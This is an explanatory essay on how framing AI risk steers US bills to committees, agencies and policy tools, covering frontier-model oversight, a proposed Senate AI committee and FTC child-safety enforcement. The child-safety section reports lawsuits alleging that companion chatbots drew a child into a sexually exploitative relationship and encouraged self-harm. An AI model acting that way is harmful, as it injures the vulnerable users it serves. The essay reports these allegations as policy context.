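# How the framing of AI risk decides which institutions govern it and with what tools

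## Frames, jurisdictions and policy instruments

The framing of AI risk is the way people describe the dangers of artificial intelligence when they want a government to act on them. They can describe the same technology as a danger to children, elections, jobs, national security or everyone's survival. The choice matters in the United States because Congress divides its work by subject and a federal agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. A bill about children and a bill about weapons go to different committees, and the officials who enforce them have different tools.

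A law on one harm, such as a duty to label AI-generated images, may leave the companies that build the most powerful AI systems largely unsupervised. Passing it may use up effort needed for a law on those companies, or it may just as plausibly make that stronger law easier to pass. Only the record of actual bills and laws can show which effect occurs.

### What a frame contains

The usual definition of framing comes from communication research. Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of something and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Frames have four functions in this account: defining a problem, diagnosing its causes, passing moral judgement on whoever caused it, and suggesting remedies. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters picked out foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist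 rebels as the source, condemned them for atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A reader who had accepted the first three steps had little left to decide about the remedy. For following a law through Congress, it is enough to define a frame as a description of a problem that covers what is wrong, who is responsible and what kind of remedy fits.

What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would certainly save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When told that 400 people would certainly die under the same programme, only 22 percent chose it. The experiment tested individuals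 choosing between two hypothetical options, so it does not show that a committee chair behaves the same way. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. He cited a survey result closer to lawmaking, in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

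*Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse* (Guber and Bosso, 2012), a review of environmental politics, reports that framing has the strongest effects on unfamiliar and technically difficult issues, and weaker effects where a frame clashes with people's existing values or meets an appealing counterframe. Advanced AI is unfamiliar and technical to most voters and many legislators, so there is some reason to expect framing to matter more for AI than for gun ownership.

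### Causal stories

The diagnosis of cause often matters most to a lawmaker. The political scientist Deborah Stone called such diagnoses causal stories in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989). As Guber and Bosso relate her argument, a bad condition becomes a public problem only once people see human action behind it and think human action could change it. Political actors therefore tell stories that attribute a harm to somebody, and "thereby claim the right to invoke government power to stop the harm". At Love Canal in New York State, residents insisted that toxic waste in the landfill under their houses had caused birth defects in their neighbourhood. If they had accepted the defects as misfortune, nobody would have had a duty to clean up.

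The open textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* sets out Stone's four kinds of causal story: accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a hospital's network. If the break-in is seen as an accident, nobody is at fault. If a criminal told the agent to do it, the story is intentional and leads to a prosecutor. If a contractor installed the agent to improve security and it went wrong, the harm is inadvertent, and better rules for installing such software seem to be the answer. The mechanical story concerns things with no will of their own that people have "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain results. Stone published that wording in 2002, and it fits a modern AI model well. The mechanical story directs attention to the company that trained the model.

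A new frame can bring in new policy instruments, as happened with federal paperwork in the United States. Weiss (1989), in *The powers of problem definition*, traces half a century of complaints about federal forms. Until 1974 the dominant view in Washington was that the government needed information and that citizens failed to appreciate why. In line with this view, the Federal Reports Act of 1942 let officials decide what they needed to know, and treated a burden as unreasonable mainly when two agencies asked for the same information. A central budget office reviewed the requests and approved nearly all of them. Then President Ford and a group of legislators began describing the same forms as bureaucratic overreach. New instruments followed, including a cap on the total burden each agency could impose, and in 1980 Congress replaced the old act with the Paperwork Reduction Act.

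Weiss did not see the change as inevitable, and stressed that participants keep fighting over the definition of a problem long after a law has passed. She also notes that before Ford, the only committees in Congress that talked about reducing paperwork were the small business committees, which had no jurisdiction over it, and that this description of the problem was available for years without leading to a law.

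### How a bill reaches an agency

A venue is a body with authority to decide on an issue, such as a committee, agency, court or state legislature. Its jurisdiction is the range of subjects on which it may lawfully act. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a theory of policy change on the movement of issues between venues. A policy instrument is the tool a law uses, such as a disclosure duty, licence, audit, fine, export control or ban. One causal story can support several instruments. For example, governments that blame smoking for cancer have paid for education campaigns, put warnings on packets, taxed cigarettes and banned smoking indoors.

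When a member of the House of Representatives introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees, though in practice the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, chooses them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* (2020), the choice depends mainly on the House rules, which list each committee's subjects. These subjects are broad policy areas rather than agencies or programmes, so one topic can belong to several committees. For roads, the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee handles building and maintenance, Appropriations handles annual funding, and Ways and Means handles the use of general revenue for highways. Energy and Commerce handles vehicle safety because the House treats it as consumer protection.

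In the House of Representatives, the Speaker can send a bill that covers several subjects to several committees, and names one as primary. Each committee should then act only on the parts within its own subjects, and the House usually defers to the primary committee on whether the bill goes forward. Under precedents in the House rules manual, a committee generally may not report a bill (send it to the full chamber) if the House has not referred the subject to it. The Senate also refers bills by subject, usually to the single committee responsible for the bill's main subject.

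Referrals also set precedents. Once a committee has received a bill, it has a claim on later bills of the same type, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this is true even if the original referral was a mistake that nobody corrected. If the bill becomes law, the House presumes that amendments to it belong to the committee where it began. An early description of a new technology can therefore determine which committee handles the subject for years.

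In June 2023, Axios reported that senators were still working out which committee had jurisdiction over AI, while agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission and the Education Department commented on its uses in their own fields. Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, compared the situation to the early internet, over which more than 18 agencies ended up with some authority. An executive at the software company Workday, however, thought such a broad subject needed many participants. When no committee has jurisdiction over AI as a whole, a bill's wording has more influence on which committee handles it.

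The receiving committee holds hearings, amends the text and votes on it. Its members decide whom the law will bind, what those people must do and who will enforce it. A hearing alone is weak evidence of where a law will come from, since some committees interpret their power to investigate more broadly than others do. If both chambers then pass the same text and the president signs it, the statute names an agency and lists its powers, which might include writing detailed rules, demanding documents, inspecting premises, imposing fines or suing. The agency can use only the powers listed. For example, a consumer protection agency that discovers a weapons risk cannot create a licensing requirement for it unless the statute allows it to.

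Courts interpret the statute when a company challenges the agency. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because the text is ambiguous, which makes vague authority less useful to agencies than it was. Courts can also strike down the statute itself, for instance on free speech grounds.

Each step uses up political capital, the limited attention, floor time, goodwill and bargaining power available to lawmakers and advocates. Sponsors can use less of it by attaching their text to a legislative vehicle, a bill that is likely to pass anyway, such as the yearly defence authorisation. The worry about narrow AI laws matters because political capital is scarce. A frame-bound law is limited in scope and tools to the harm named in its frame. Passing one can make another law less likely to pass (displacement)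 or make a stronger law more likely (a stepping stone).

### States and preemption

State legislatures can regulate AI under their general power to protect residents, without authorization from Congress. They often leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. Without a federal law in place, several have acted on the most powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs to June 2026, covers measures approved in California, New York and Illinois and others pending in Michigan and Massachusetts.

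Preemption is the power of federal law to override state law on the same subject. It derives from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also find preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one, or where Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. A federal law may set a floor that states can exceed or a ceiling that they cannot. The state laws that a federal law overrides need not cover the same matters it regulates. For example, Congress could regulate only chatbots for children and still override state laws on catastrophic risk.

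In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt them. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

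### Frontier models and the five questions

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators need a concrete test, so they often use the amount of computation used to train the model, sometimes together with the developer's revenue or computing costs. American laws commonly set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union uses a lower threshold, 10²⁵, and can also designate models below it.

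Frontier oversight is public supervision of the companies that build frontier AI models, aimed at preventing catastrophic harm. CSIS found that American state bills generally set the threshold for such harm at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. Most also cover the loss of human control over the AI. The cyber risk is already concrete. In April 2026, the developer Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could independently find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems.

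Five questions show how far a law reaches the companies that build such models.

1. Does the law bind developers? Schools, platforms and political campaigns can follow rules about how they use a model, but they cannot retrain it or guard its weights, the numbers that make it up. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their duties on developers alone. The earlier S.B. 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, also covered auditors and the companies that supply computing power.

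2. Does it apply before release and to internal use? Many product rules begin to apply when the public gets the product. By then a thief may have copied the weights, or the developer's own staff may have run the model inside company systems for months. Mythos had its hacking ability before anyone outside could use it.

3. Can officials examine the model? If they cannot, they depend on the developer's account of it. Publishing a safety framework, a document on risks and precautions, is among the commonest duties in the laws that CSIS compared, and the developer writes that document. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation does test models before release under agreements with five companies, but the order that President Trump issued in June 2026 keeps such access voluntary.

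4. Must developers report incidents? A break-in or a near miss inside a company may never become public, and officials who hear of only a few cannot see a pattern. New York allows 72 hours for a report. California and the EU's code of practice vary the deadline with severity.

5. Can officials order a fix or a stop? An agency without this power may find a danger and have to wait for the harm before it can seek a penalty. S.B. 1047 would have obliged developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York does so. Strictly, that was a duty to have a switch. An official's power to order its use is a separate provision, and a law can contain either without the other.

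These questions test whether a law reaches frontier developers, not whether it is worthwhile overall. A statute that keeps sexualised chatbots away from twelve-year-olds could get a no on all five and still do what its sponsors promised.

### One model, four descriptions

In a hypothetical case, four members of the House each draft a bill about a new model that makes a charming companion, imitates any voice from a short recording, does most of a junior accountant's work and finds flaws in software.

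| The model as a threat to | Who is responsible | Likely House committee | Likely agency | First tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | The company offering it to minors | Energy and Commerce | Federal Trade Commission | Age assurance |
| An election | Whoever spreads a fake recording of a candidate | House Administration | Federal Election Commission | Label or watermark |
| Jobs | Employers who replace staff | Education and Workforce | Department of Labor | Notice of layoffs, retraining money |
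| National security | Foreign states and criminals who obtain it | Foreign Affairs | Department of Commerce | Export control |

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a birth date to checking identity documents. Checking documents is called age verification. A watermark is a machine-readable signal in AI-generated content that shows its origin. The committees in the table follow from the House's list of subjects, and a skilful drafter could change most of them by adding a clause or two. The children's bill goes to the same committee as vehicle safety because both are treated as consumer protection. The jobs bill places its duties on employers, so it may not affect the developer.

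The national security bill differs in that export controls can bind a developer at once. In June 2026 the federal government used them to block non-US citizens from Mythos and from Fable, another Anthropic model. Export controls govern who may have a model, but like the other three first tools, they do not by themselves oblige anyone to test it. A fifth member might describe the same model as a possible cause of mass death, but the House's list of jurisdictions has no entry for catastrophic technological risk, so the Parliamentarian would have to refer the bill according to whatever else it mentioned.

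## Predicting which committee and agency a frame will reach

Congress wrote its lists of committee subjects long before frontier AI models existed. Most of the House list comes from nineteenth- and twentieth-century precedents that Congress codified in 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*. To predict where an AI bill will go, one also needs to know how new subjects are assigned to committees.

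The best-known account comes from the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones (1991) in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They followed eight American issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking, car safety and child abuse. Their central concept is the policy image, the way people understand and discuss a policy.

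According to the theory, an industry and sympathetic officials who share an enthusiasm for a new technology build institutions that suit it, typically one committee and one agency. Outsiders leave the subject alone because it looks technical. Then critics attach a different image to the technology, which gives other committees a reason to discuss it. For example, once critics link electricity generation to polluted rivers, a committee that handles water pollution but not energy can hold a hearing. Critics testify, reporters cover the testimony, more people meet the critical image, and other committees and courts take an interest. Their involvement strengthens that image further. This feedback would explain why a policy can stay almost unchanged for decades and then change within a few years.

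Baumgartner and Jones note that every policy has several competing images, but public attention tends to settle on one at a time. Different venues can also accept different images at the same time, so a change in the image newspapers present may not reach every committee.

### Nuclear power

In the mid-1950s Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Congress had given nuclear policy to a single House-Senate committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the committee's jurisdiction over civilian and military nuclear matters as exclusive. The committee was also the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to legislate. The agency it oversaw, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Opponents who lost there had almost nowhere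 else in Washington to take their case.

Twenty years later the public associated the same technology with danger, and the arrangement was breaking down. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to take environmental reviews seriously. In 1974 Congress split up the commission and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress then moved most of the joint committee's civilian jurisdiction to ordinary standing committees and abolished the joint committee in August 1977.

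To test the theory, Baumgartner and Jones coded decades of magazine and newspaper coverage and congressional hearings, along with regulatory data, share prices and what they called "reality checks" on the underlying problem. In their book, coverage of nuclear power turned mostly hostile around the end of the 1960s, and critical hearings multiplied in the years that followed. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant cannot have started this change, which was already a decade old.

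The timing shows that the public image of nuclear power changed before the famous accident, but it doesn't show that this change discouraged utilities from building new reactors. Construction costs were rising over the same years, and after 1973 demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Either trend would have discouraged them whatever the public thought of reactors.

Even when nobody disputes the image of a problem, the choice of policy instrument remains open, as with smoking. Baumgartner and Jones note that policy on drug abuse and child abuse ranges from education and treatment to criminal penalties. Agreement in Congress that chatbots should not harm children will therefore do little to help a forecaster predict whether the law will require warnings, age checks or changes to the model.

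### Biotechnology

The image of American biotechnology changed in the opposite direction, from alarming to routine. The political scientist Adam Sheingate traced the change in *Promotion versus Precaution* (2006). In the 1970s, people worried about the research itself. Scientists feared that recombined DNA might escape from laboratories, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of Harvard's experiments. Members of Congress drafted bills for a new regulatory system, but none passed.

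By the 1980s companies had biotechnology products to sell, and the Reagan White House argued that regulators should judge a product by its characteristics, not by how it was made. In its Coordinated Framework of 1986, it concluded that existing statutes were broadly sufficient. Medicines and most foods went to the Food and Drug Administration, plants to the Department of Agriculture, and pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency. Treating a modified tomato like any other tomato removed the need for a biotechnology regulator and left critics without a single venue in which to argue about the technology as a whole.

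The old statutes were an odd fit for some of the new products. The Food and Drug Administration approved a fast-growing salmon in 2015 under its rules for animal drugs, treating the inserted DNA as the drug. In 2016 the Department of Agriculture told a university researcher that it would not regulate his gene-edited mushroom, because the authority it was using covered plant pests and it had no reason to think the mushroom was one. Neither outcome proves that the products were unsafe, but the agencies could act only through definitions that Congress had written for something else. An AI policy that only told each agency to apply existing law would have the same limit. It could cover a chatbot that gives medical advice or a program that screens job applicants, but it would be harder to apply to a model that no customer has used yet.

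### How committees gain jurisdiction

When the image of a subject changes, a committee may become interested in it without gaining any right to the bills. King (1994), in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions*, uses the term "common law" jurisdiction for the claims that committees build up through referral precedents. He argues that committees gained new jurisdiction through these precedents rather than through the major reforms of the House rules in 1946, 1974 and 1980.

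In his later book, *Turf Wars*, King attributes the movement to legislators looking for subjects that will help them get re-elected and to parliamentarians having to send ambiguous bills somewhere. Jonathan Gould writes in the *Yale Law Journal* that parliamentarians, like judges, hear arguments from opposing sides and decide as little as possible, and that they follow precedent even more strictly than courts do.

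Committees defend their jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes a House chairman: "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs." Three House committees could plausibly claim a bill on selling AI services abroad, because one has jurisdiction over "foreign commerce generally", another over "international economic policy" and a third over "reciprocal trade agreements".

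Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests that new venues will take up an issue when its image changes. King's work corrects this on a practical point. When precedent decides where bills are referred, the new venues' interest appears first in hearings and speeches, while bills keep going to whichever committee received the last similar one. A forecaster who counts hearings will therefore expect jurisdiction to move sooner than it does.

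### Rival explanations

Interested parties may choose the venue first and then find a frame to match, which political scientists call venue shopping. California's treatment of nuclear power is a clear example. In 1976 the state barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the waste. Federal law reserved radiation safety for the national government, but California had jurisdiction over the economics of power plants, so it defended the ban as an economic measure. It argued that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to close, at great cost to electricity customers. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1983 and declined to look for the state's real motive.

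The theory already includes part of this rival explanation. Baumgartner and Jones say that economic interests become powerful by constructing institutions to support themselves. The disagreement is over what breaks such arrangements, and whether a new description of an issue can do it without a powerful group backing it.

The history of the AI race between the United States and China suggests that the same event can affect framing very differently in different places. This is a problem for those who explain changes in framing by events such as accidents or attacks. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* begins that history with the Go match of March 2016, in which the program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", and in July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in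 AI by 2030. An American commission later complained that the Go match had not produced the same response in the United States. Americans reacted instead to the Chinese plan, which they read as the opening of a new Cold War. Canada had published a strategy in March 2017, also with ambitions of global leadership, and it caused no such alarm.

Boine concludes that the Cold War story made export controls seem natural and cooperation on safety seem naive. The comparison with Canada gives this some support, but it is confounded because China is a military rival and Canada is an ally. Someone who thinks states respond to power and use stories to explain themselves afterwards could accept this chronology and still reject the conclusion.

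Finally, people who favour a policy instrument may look for problems to apply it to. *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation* (Voß and Simons, 2014) examines emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Economists, consultants, think tanks and firms that expected to profit from the new markets had developed and promoted it. Voß and Simons call such a network an instrument constituency. Its members promise that the tool will work and expect it to bring them jobs and status. Voß and Simons say shared practices hold these groups together more than shared convictions do, so members need not agree about much else. In AI policy, companies that sell age checks and organisations that test models both have reasons to recommend their own speciality. Those interests are not evidence against either tool, but they mean the same proposal may appear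 under several frames.

All of these explanations can be true of the same law, so a single case is poor evidence for any of them. The order of events helps to distinguish them.

| Explanation | What should come first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A new image draws in new venues | Coverage and testimony change tone, then unfamiliar committees hold hearings | New committees join in while the tone stays the same |
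| Interests choose a venue, then a frame | One group keeps its goal and changes its description as it moves between venues | Groups keep their description even when it costs them a friendly venue |
| Events change frames | Tone shifts soon after an incident, in many venues at once | Tone shifts before the incident, or similar places react in opposite ways |
| Instruments look for problems | The same legal text appears under one harm after another | Drafters change the tool when the stated harm changes |

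One AI bill has a long enough history to test this. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given a firm legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, a testing body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The committee's headline, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, did not mention safety. By the time the sponsors reintroduced the bill in February 2026, the administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026) referred to a global race. That October one of the sponsors, Maria Cantwell, published principles for regulating AI, and Roll Call's headline was about safety: *Sen. Maria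 Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

So the proposal for a federal role in testing models has persisted, and stayed with the same committee, while its framing has shifted among innovation, competition and safety. This looks more like a policy tool being attached to different problems, or sponsors pursuing a settled aim, than a new framing bringing the issue to a new committee. One bill can't show which of the first two explanations is right, but it is a reason not to assume that a change in vocabulary has changed the committee or the policy tool.

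### AI frames in Congress

There is some systematic evidence on how members of Congress describe AI, though it is old for this subject. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 messages from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used automated text analysis to find three frames: innovation (growth and productivity), ethics (bias, rights, accountability and safety), and competition (mainly with China).

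Members of Congress used the innovation frame in 417 Twitter messages and the ethics frame in 413, or 28 percent each. They used the competition frame in 187, about 13 percent, and at least 460 messages contained none of the three. The public used the innovation frame in 19 percent of messages, ethics in 5 percent and competition in 4 percent. At least on Twitter, legislators were much more likely than the public to discuss AI as an ethical matter.

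Schiff then used time-series models to see whether a rise in one group's attention came before a rise in another's. Public attention to AI predicted later attention in Congress, but when he split the results by frame, this held only for the innovation frame. Public discussion of ethics did not predict later attention in Congress, although advocates of public participation expect ordinary people to have the most influence on ethics. He warns that the method can only hint at causation.

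The study is also limited as a guide to forecasting venues. It covers Twitter messages, which parliamentarians do not refer to committees as they do bills. Its period ends before the security turn of 2026, and its ethics category combines safety with bias and privacy, so the counts cannot show how often anyone in Congress was talking about catastrophe. A study that coded the text of AI bills and matched each bill to its referral would be more useful.

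### A procedure

The theory and the precedents together suggest a way to predict a proposal's route.

1. Name the harm and the culprit, using the operative text of the bill. Ignore the title and the press release. A bill that requires employers to announce layoffs is a labour bill, even if its sponsor introduces it with a speech about human extinction.

2. Find the committee with the nearest precedent. If the bill amends an existing law, start with the committee that wrote that law. If it stands alone, look for recent bills with similar text and see who received them. Do this separately for each chamber, because the answers can differ. House members would expect a bill on exporting AI chips to go to Foreign Affairs. In the Senate export controls belong to the Banking Committee, which is why the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic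 Risks* (2026) records its members asking for a vote on a chip bill.

3. Find the agency that the committee's statutes already use. Its members oversee that agency and will tend to write it into new bills. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026), Senate Commerce oversees the Federal Trade Commission and NIST, along with several other science and communications bodies.

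4. List the agency's present powers, and keep them apart from any that the bill would add. Then put the five questions to the result.

Take a Senate bill to test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks. The harm is catastrophic misuse, and the responsible party is the developer. The nearest precedent is the Future of AI Innovation Act, so the bill goes to the Commerce Committee, and the likely agency is NIST. NIST writes standards and runs tests, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. If the bill only assigns the subject to NIST, developers will still decide whether to give it access to their models. Any binding power has to be written into the bill, and the sponsors will have to win votes for each one.

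It is harder to predict which committee would handle the same bill in the House. The Science Committee handles NIST, Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection, and both have an interest in AI. When House Democrats set up a party commission on AI in December 2025, they made the senior Democrats of both committees co-chairs by virtue of their posts, as Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reported. Precedent decides which committee receives a bill, but party leaders can still favor one committee because they decide whose work reaches the floor. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that he would look to Energy and Commerce on AI, according to the Miami Herald.

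An analogy, like a press release, has no effect on referral until someone writes it into a bill. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants to regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, according to Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*. In the Senate, the Armed Services Committee handles nuclear weapons and the Commerce Committee handles aeroplanes. Under aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner's design before an airline can carry passengers in it. A bill that copied this law would require approval before release, and it would stay with Commerce, which already has the strongest claim.

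### The dispute over a Senate select committee

In November 2026 senators were arguing about whether AI should have its own committee. Democrats had just won control of the Senate and were debating how to set up guardrails in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee in September, saying that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona had made a similar request.

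Sen. John Hickenlooper took up the idea of a select committee in a 19 November letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the contest for majority leader (Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, 2026). The letter covers lost entry-level jobs, energy bills, farmers' water, concentrated wealth, war, blackouts and terrorism. Hickenlooper asks for outside evaluation of models and action on cyber and biological risks, and suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He writes that a select committee could "complement the work of our other relevant committees", but does not specify which bills, if any, it would receive.

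Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, objected to the proposal. Ron Wyden of Oregon asked how wide the new committee's scope would be. Van Hollen suggested a joint committee on AI's wider economic effects instead.

Hickenlooper's committee fails at the second step of the procedure because existing committees already cover nearly every harm in his letter: the labour committee covers jobs, the energy committee covers blackouts, and several cover terrorism. Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* has a sharper version of the same problem. It opens with an Anthropic scientist's estimate of a more than ten percent chance that AI destroys humanity within a decade. But the tasks it proposes for the committee are hearings and studies on subjects that existing committees already cover: national security,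 workers, children, privacy, elections, infrastructure, energy and American leadership.

Wyden's question therefore matters most. The Senate can let a select committee receive and report bills, as it does with the one on intelligence, or limit it to investigation. Gallego asks for subpoena power and "actionable legislative recommendations", which suggests the weaker version. There is a recent precedent. In 2024 Schumer and three colleagues spent almost a year on AI, held eight forums for the whole Senate, and then handed their recommendations to the standing committees, which had to work out what was possible (Fortune, 2024). A select committee limited to investigation could use subpoenas to force companies to disclose what they know about their models, but it would still have to persuade Commerce to move a bill.

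King's account would lead us to expect Cruz's resistance, because he chairs the committee with the best existing claim to jurisdiction. He may be protecting that jurisdiction, but he might equally dislike what the new committee would recommend. His objection will count even after he loses the chair, because a minority can filibuster the resolution that creates a select committee. According to Hickenlooper's letter, the Democrats will have at most 56 seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate.

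Van Hollen's version, a joint committee on AI, would probably only study and report, because no permanent joint committee has had the power to legislate since the atomic energy committee ended in 1977. An economic remit would also draw attention towards employers, wages and household costs, and away from what happens inside a developer before release. Giving the new committee the old one's exclusive powers would let it legislate, but the atomic energy committee used its concentrated expertise and authority largely on the industry's behalf for two decades.

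Part of the case for a new body is that Commerce has treated AI mainly as a source of growth. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes a March 2026 subcommittee hearing dominated by industry witnesses. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of how a venue reinforces its image of an issue. But the majority party picks most of the witnesses, and the majority is about to change. Cantwell, as the senior Democrat, is next in line for the chair, and she has already published a plan for federal testing. If Commerce changes its approach under her, the party in control will have mattered more than the venue, and senators will have less reason to use floor time to create a new body. Either way, if the resolution creating that body doesn't give it the power to report bills, the forecast for a Senate testing bill would still be Commerce as the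 committee and NIST as the agency.

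## The child safety and consumer protection route

Bills that present AI as a danger to children often leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). State attorneys general do similar work under their states' laws. Both treat a chatbot as a consumer product and ask whether the company behind it has wronged its users.

Much of the account of how chatbots harm children comes from parents. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a 2024 lawsuit against chatbots on Character.AI, a service whose characters include cartoon figures and supposed therapists. The suit alleged that the chatbots drew a child into a sexually exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) reports 13 lawsuits over chatbots by March 2026, most of them from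 parents whose children had harmed themselves or tried to. Legislators took up many of the same complaints, including the lack of age checks and parental controls, and designs that encourage emotional dependence.

### Powers of the FTC and the attorneys general

The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company has probably deceived people if it advertises a companion app as safe for teenagers when its own tests found otherwise. If the app encourages self-harm, the FTC could call it unfair even without a false claim by the company.

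Most cases end in a settlement in which the company accepts an order, often for 20 years, and faces fines if it breaks the terms. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of recovering consumers' money, which was to go straight to court. The agency can seek fines when a company breaks a more specific rule, such as those under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of data only from children under 13. In August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle federal claims under that act, one of the largest recoveries in the act's history, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*.

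A settlement can occasionally require a company to delete software. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers settled claims that its diet app for children had collected their data without parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms it had built from the data. That remedy depended on how the company had obtained the data, so it would not help against a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained data.

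The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without suspecting them of a violation. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from users' attention to their companion chatbots and how they test the chatbots for harm before and after release. The orders do not require the companies to change anything.

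Congress has punished the FTC before for going too far on children's behalf. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children, and the *Washington Post* warned that it would become a "great national nanny". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) applies this history to AI. In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for rules on children's advertising. The agency can still write rules on other subjects, but the procedure is slow, so it mostly acts against one company at a time.

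State attorneys general enforce similar bans, and many can seek a fine for a first violation. Their settlements can impose duties that a legislature would otherwise have to enact. TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to adopt usage limits and age verification, as Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal* reports. Such a settlement binds only the company that signs it. Without a settlement, a protection can disappear when the business is sold. Character.AI voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. When its parent company went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could lift the restrictions.

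All these powers depend on a company's dealings with consumers. Unfairness covers likely injuries, so the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. But a company can launch a chatbot without showing it to the FTC, whereas a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. The agency therefore tends to learn of problems from complaints, reporters and lawsuits. A developer that uses a new model only internally has no customers to mislead or injure with it, and the FTC may never hear of the model.

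### Bills in Congress

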